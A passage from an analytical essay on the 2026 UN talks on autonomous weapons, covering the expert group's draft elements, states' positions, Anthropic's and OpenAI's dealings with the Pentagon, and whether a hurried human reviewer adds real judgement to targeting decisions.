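On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument. The elements bind nobody, and they leave open whether the instrument will be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, summarised them the following week, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*:

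- a description of the weapons covered;
- confirmation that the law of war applies to them, with related prohibitions;
- a requirement of control and human judgement, with measures for exercising it;
- measures to reduce risk during a weapon's life, on the basis that people can understand its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

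The description depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its makers intended. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before the group adopted the description that a "specific group of targets" means targets that the personnel have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the weapon determines which objects belong to it, the description covers the weapon. So a weapon sent after six particular tanks seems to fall outside the text, while one sent after "tanks" or "armed men" falls within it, because the machine determines what the word applies to.

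The July draft contained four measures for exercising judgement and control, which Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to keep:

1. A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a human can assess whether its use is lawful.
2. Users limit the types of target, the area, the duration, the scale and the number of engagements.
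3. Only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission.
4. Someone can deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

Assessing whether an attack is lawful depends almost entirely on judgement about context. Setting limits on area and duration also takes such judgement, from someone who knows the district, but a machine can then enforce them with a map and a clock. Engineers could test the off switch and the controls on changing the mission without knowing anything about the war, but someone still has to judge when to use the switch.

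The July draft also prohibited using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. Applying this clause also depends on context, because a weapon's effects may be easy to foresee at sea but impossible to foresee in a market town. So does the duty to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, accepts that a well-designed weapon could comply with the principle of distinction, but holds that weighing harm against advantage requires human judgement, because it depends on values and on how the particular situation is interpreted.

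Delegates spent much of the September session on the order of the words "human", "judgement" and "control". The group's *Rolling Text* of December 2025 had required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Israel objected that this encouraged people to read it as continuous human control over the weapon, and supported "control and human judgment", the order the chair had suggested. Portugal insisted that control must be human. The British delegate replied that human mechanisms are only some of the controls an army needs, but that judgement has to stay human. The order affects whether a limit built into the software, such as a boundary the weapon can't cross, counts as control. It seems reasonable to count it, provided that a person who knew the area drew the boundary.

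The later changes did more damage. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others weakened widely supported provisions. The final text dropped references to ethical considerations, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Stop Killer Robots had argued that people can't adequately understand a weapon's effects without the last four properties. The text still calls for users to understand what the weapon will do, but no longer names the properties that would make this possible.

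Some states that joined the consensus also interpreted it narrowly. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. Austria, which wants a treaty, said the result was well below its expectations but still a solid basis for negotiations.

### A vote of 163 to 5, and two more years

In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

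The Convention works by consensus, however, so any party can block a decision. Before the Convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports, but the proposal failed. Early on 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. In 2028 the group is to recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

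Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding text was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, since the experts' task is now to develop an instrument and not just its elements. But the states that opposed a treaty this year can block one again in 2028.

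Austria's main argument for binding rules is that without them, each country will interpret the law of war in its own way. Panama added that courts need to know who is responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it. Russia answered that existing law fully applies to these weapons, that nobody has made a convincing case for new restrictions, and that states should choose their own methods of control. Like Arkin, it also claimed that the weapons could reduce harm, but its delegate offered no figures. The United States likewise considers existing law sufficient and proposed spending five years on a non-binding document. It also has other reasons to avoid binding rules, since its 2025 National Security Strategy promises American dominance in these weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

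Existing law already forbids commanders from sending a weapon into a village without regard to whom it will hit. It sets no limit on how long a weapon may search or how large an area it may cover. A treaty could set such limits, but the draft would not have. The Red Cross delegate pointed out that the draft's measures set no maximum area or duration, and gave this as a reason states could accept them. A binding version of that text would therefore require commanders to set limits but let them choose the numbers.

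The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants two prohibitions that would leave less to the commander's judgement. One covers unpredictable weapons, because a user who can't foresee what a weapon will hit has no basis for a judgement. The other covers weapons that target people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians, the wounded and people who are surrendering. It also warns that police might use them, and that states or armed groups might modify or misuse them.

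It would restrict the remaining weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military objective, but a civilian bus that is a lawful target while carrying troops in the morning may be carrying shoppers again by the time the weapon detects it.

Under these rules, no machine would have to apply the word "civilian" to a person. But unless a person selected the target, armies would have to give up some attacks the law now allows, including attacks on that bus while the troops are aboard. Supporters of Arkin would add that the rules would ban any future weapon that spared civilians better than soldiers do.

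If the Convention never produces a treaty, its supporters could negotiate it elsewhere, as the countries that wanted to ban landmines did in the 1990s. The United States didn't ratify the landmine treaty, but WGCU reports that it gradually stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpiles. That gives some hope for a treaty without the major powers, though it doesn't prove that the landmine treaty changed American policy.

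### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Meanwhile, Anthropic had tried to set its own limit through its terms, which prohibit using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed the company to change these terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, saying that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that the oversight needed to protect civilians and soldiers didn't exist yet. Varella reports that the government responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

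Amodei's claim is about what the systems can do now, so it would no longer hold if they became reliable enough, whereas Heyns's objection would still apply. A model's maker presumably knows its faults better than most outsiders do, and Amodei was arguing against a sale. But he didn't say what error rate would be low enough. His refusal also didn't cover decision-support systems, and the military went on using Claude in the war on Iran.

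Hours after the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement reportedly bars the military from using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If that is the whole restriction, its strength depends on American policy, and soon afterwards the American delegation in Geneva was refusing to accept the term "human control".

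### Whether a hurried person adds anything

All these rules face the objection that a person who is rushed or badly informed adds no understanding to the decision. The objection is hard to dismiss, given the participants who followed a robot's random advice and the reviewers who approved the school in Minab.

Take an officer in the herding district whose machine has labelled all 200 armed people "fighter", though only 20 are. If she sees nothing but the labels, her approval can't depend on who the people really are, and

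P(fighter | label and approval) = P(fighter | label) = 20 / 200 = 10%

If the officer only adds her signature, the share of fighters stays at 20 out of 200 people, or 10%. Suppose instead that she can telephone a village elder who knows which pastures the herders are using that day, and that his answers rule out 150 of the 180 herders. Of the 50 people left, 20 are fighters. Her call has raised the share from 10% to 40%, though that would still be a dreadful basis for an attack.

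She also needs time. If each call takes three minutes, she can check 20 labels an hour. If the machine sends her 200, she has 18 seconds for each and will have to stop calling. The ICRC (2019) likewise says that anyone who supervises an autonomous system needs situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so. In September the Red Cross and several states asked the chair to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which his revised wording had left out. Such a limit could help this officer more than the word "meaningful" would, because it could give her time to make the calls.

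The result was partly due to the elder's information, and a program given the same information might have crossed off the same 150 people. But the officer thought of calling him, and if he mentions that there is a wedding in the village and that guests fire rifles in the air, she can use that as well, though nobody had planned for it. Perhaps a language model could too, but an army would have to test that before relying on it.

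Sometimes people have less than 18 seconds to act. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, and argued that a person couldn't meaningfully intervene while the system is running. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked in 2025 whether people could exercise their judgement earlier, before the weapon selects a target. For air defence they surely have to. Before switching the system on, an officer can find out which civilian flights are due, so she may know more about the airspace than someone who has two seconds to look at a blip. But her judgement goes out of date, and if an airliner strays into the area an hour later, its safety depends on someone noticing in time to switch the system off.

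Bangladesh's delegate feared that if the text allowed indirect control, human involvement might become "merely remote or procedural". Deciding in advance seems less of a problem than deciding without enough knowledge. A planner who studied a valley for a week has exercised more judgement than an operator who spends 18 seconds approving each target there.

Even if an operator adds no understanding when she approves a label, investigators can identify her afterwards, which partly meets Panama's concern about responsibility. But if she had no way to check the label, blaming her would mainly protect the officers who decided how many labels she would get in an hour.
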